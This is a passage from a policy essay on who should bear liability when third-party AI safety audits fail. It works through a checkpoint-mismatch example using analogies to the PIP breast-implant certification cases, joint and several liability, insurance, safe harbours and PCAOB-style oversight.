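The closest European precedent is *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15). Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants made by the French company PIP, which secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system and monitored it through visits announced in advance. Schmitt argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

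The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could claim damages.

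Later rulings differed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's own claim in 2017. In 2020, it held in a health insurer's case that a certifier could be liable for culpably breaching its duties, and returned the case to a lower court. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years, so a certifier could no longer defend itself by arguing that such audits were not required.

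The reasoning in *Schmitt* would make warnings very important in an AI audit. A lead auditor that saw the log entry for 16 March would have had evidence that the model had changed, and would find it hard to justify doing nothing. But if auditors have to act only after a warning, they have a reason not to look for one. They must therefore also be required to carry out a minimum set of checks, such as comparing the tested version with the released one.

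Even if the lead owed the victims a duty, the victims would still have to show that its mistake caused their harm. The developer's lawyers could argue that checkpoint B was no more helpful to an attacker than checkpoint A, and that a retest would have led to the same release. Since nobody tested checkpoint B before release, the victims might have to commission the test themselves.

### Dividing a loss of 100

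Suppose a court puts the loss at 100 and assigns 60 to the developer, 25 to the lead auditor and 15 to the biosecurity evaluator, which can pay only 3. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can seek the full amount from any of them, and a party that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
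|---|---|---|
| The developer and lead can pay | 60 + 25 + 3 = 88 | 100 |
| The developer is bankrupt | 25 + 3 = 28 | 100, if the lead can pay 97 |

In the first row, the liability rule determines who bears the missing 12. Several liability leaves it with the victim, who did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability passes it to the developer and the lead. If they share it in proportion to fault, the developer pays about 8.5 more and the lead about 3.5 more, which seems clearly fairer than leaving the loss with the victim.

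In the second row, the lead would pay almost four times its share because another party had run out of money. This isn't a remote possibility, since AI could plausibly cause losses far larger than a developer's assets.

Legislators have tried compromises. In private lawsuits under the main US securities law, defendants who didn't knowingly break the law generally owe only their own share, plus a limited part of what the others can't pay. For most investors' claims, that extra amount can't exceed half of the defendant's own share. Under that cap, if the developer were bankrupt, the lead would owe at most 37.5 and the victim would recover up to 40.5. California uses joint and several liability for a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but several liability for pain and suffering. An injured person might therefore recover the full cost of treatment but only part of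 the damages for pain and suffering.

### Deterrence and withdrawal

Liability does less to make auditors careful when they can't pay what they would owe. Suppose a further check would cost the evaluator 1 and cut the chance of this loss from 10% to zero. If the evaluator could pay its full share of 15, the check would save it 1.5 on average and be worth doing. Because it can pay only 3, the check saves it 0.3 on average, so on financial grounds alone it would skip it. Joint and several liability partly fixes this, because the lead has to cover the shortfall and so has a reason to insist on the check.

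The lead also has a reason to avoid small evaluators. It might hire a large consultancy that can pay 15, even if a nonprofit laboratory with little money knows far more about biology. The laboratory's managers may also decide that one engagement isn't worth risking the rest of its work.

In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing US public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened regulation. Those that left were generally of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients tended to get better audits afterwards. This suggests that losing small auditors isn't necessarily bad, although the pressure in this case came mainly from inspections and new rules rather than from lawsuits.

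I would be wary of assuming the same for AI, because there were thousands of accountants to replace the ones who left.

Only a few organisations can run a credible biosecurity trial, and those with the most to lose from a lawsuit may be the most careful.

A cap on damages is one compromise. German law limits the liability of a listed company's auditor to €16 million for ordinary negligence, but not for deliberate wrongdoing. An AI law could set a much lower cap for small contributing auditors, hold the lead auditor liable for the rest, and remove the cap for anyone who knowingly signs a false claim.

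Liability can also discourage corrections, because an auditor that admits a mistake gives plaintiffs evidence against it. In US federal courts, plaintiffs can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. A similar rule for corrections made promptly would weaken victims' cases only slightly, since they could still use the original records.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a party from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Under an earlier version of SB 813, summarised in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, proposes a weaker protection. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, verification would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had met a heightened standard of care. The victim would then have to produce evidence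 to rebut that presumption.

This would give developers a reason to accept audits that no law requires, but it would also turn a clean report into a valuable legal asset, sold by auditors whom developers choose and pay. If the report were wrong, victims would find it harder to win a lawsuit. In the running example, the developer could invoke a certificate for a model that the evaluator never tested, and the victims would have to discover the mismatch to defeat that defense.

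The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed framework built around evaluations by CAISI would have to rely on liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", to enforce its other obligations. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The wording California adopted seems better than either version of the presumption, because it lets a court give credit for a good audit without requiring it to trust a bad one.

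### Insurance

If the evaluator were insured for its full share of 15, the victim would recover 100 even under several liability, and the lead wouldn't have to avoid small laboratories. Insurers might also insist on good practice. An insurer that had paid a claim over a version mismatch would probably ask every later applicant how it checks versions.

However, insurers need to estimate how often claims will occur and how large they will be, and AI audits have almost no claims history. One faulty tool could also lead to claims against many auditors at once. In late 2025 several US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, so affordable cover may be hard to find.

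Exclusions can also leave victims with nothing. PIP's liability insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient challenged this restriction, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the general ban on nationality discrimination in EU law did not apply to it (C-581/18). A law that requires auditors to carry insurance should therefore specify what the policy must cover. For losses too large for any insurer, the state would have to decide in advance whether to compensate victims itself.

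### An AI counterpart to the PCAOB

Lawsuits and insurance mostly matter after someone has suffered a loss, but an oversight body can inspect an auditor's work before then. The PCAOB does this for financial audits, and it can also fine firms or bar them from practice.

After two decades of inspections, its inspectors still find a disappointing number of deficient audits, though without inspections nobody would know how common they are. In 2024 they judged that the auditor had signed without enough evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the figure was 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so these aren't rates for audits in general, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

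There is better evidence that inspections help. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to allow inspections. Those open to inspection were more likely to report doubts about a client's survival and weaknesses in its controls. The possibility of an inspection seems to have been enough to change their behaviour.

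Auditors can also subvert the inspections. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and revised some of the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would be vulnerable in the same way, and probably more so, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

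The PCAOB is also politically insecure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate and the PCAOB still operates, but the SEC replaced the board's chair. A similar board for AI audits would need funding and legal powers that don't depend on the support of one administration.

Nothing at the federal level plays this role for AI yet. The White House Accord imposes no penalties and names no supervising agency, as National Law Review points out. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would introduce IVOs nationally. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate's account in the Washington Examiner, describes licensed verifiers that report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release,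 a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

CAISI would need to grow to do this well. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes it as understaffed and under-resourced. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. A piece in the Washington Examiner argues for private verifiers because the necessary tests still have to be invented. That is a good reason to have several organisations design tests, but it doesn't settle who should choose the tests for a particular audit.

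The PCAOB's most useful feature for audit chains is its authority over contributing auditors. A firm must register if it plays a "substantial role" in the audit of a listed company, for example by providing at least 20% of the hours or fees. An AI body would do better to register every auditor whose finding the final attestation depends on than to copy that threshold, because a biosecurity trial might take 10% of the hours and its result could still determine whether the model is safe to release.

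Such a body would be the best of these responses to a mistake like the lead auditor's, although victims would still need insurance or liability to compensate them. An inspector who opened the file in late April would find 7c1e in the biosecurity finding and e90b in the attestation. The body could order a correction and a retest before the model harmed anyone, without waiting for a victim who could prove that the auditor owed them a duty.
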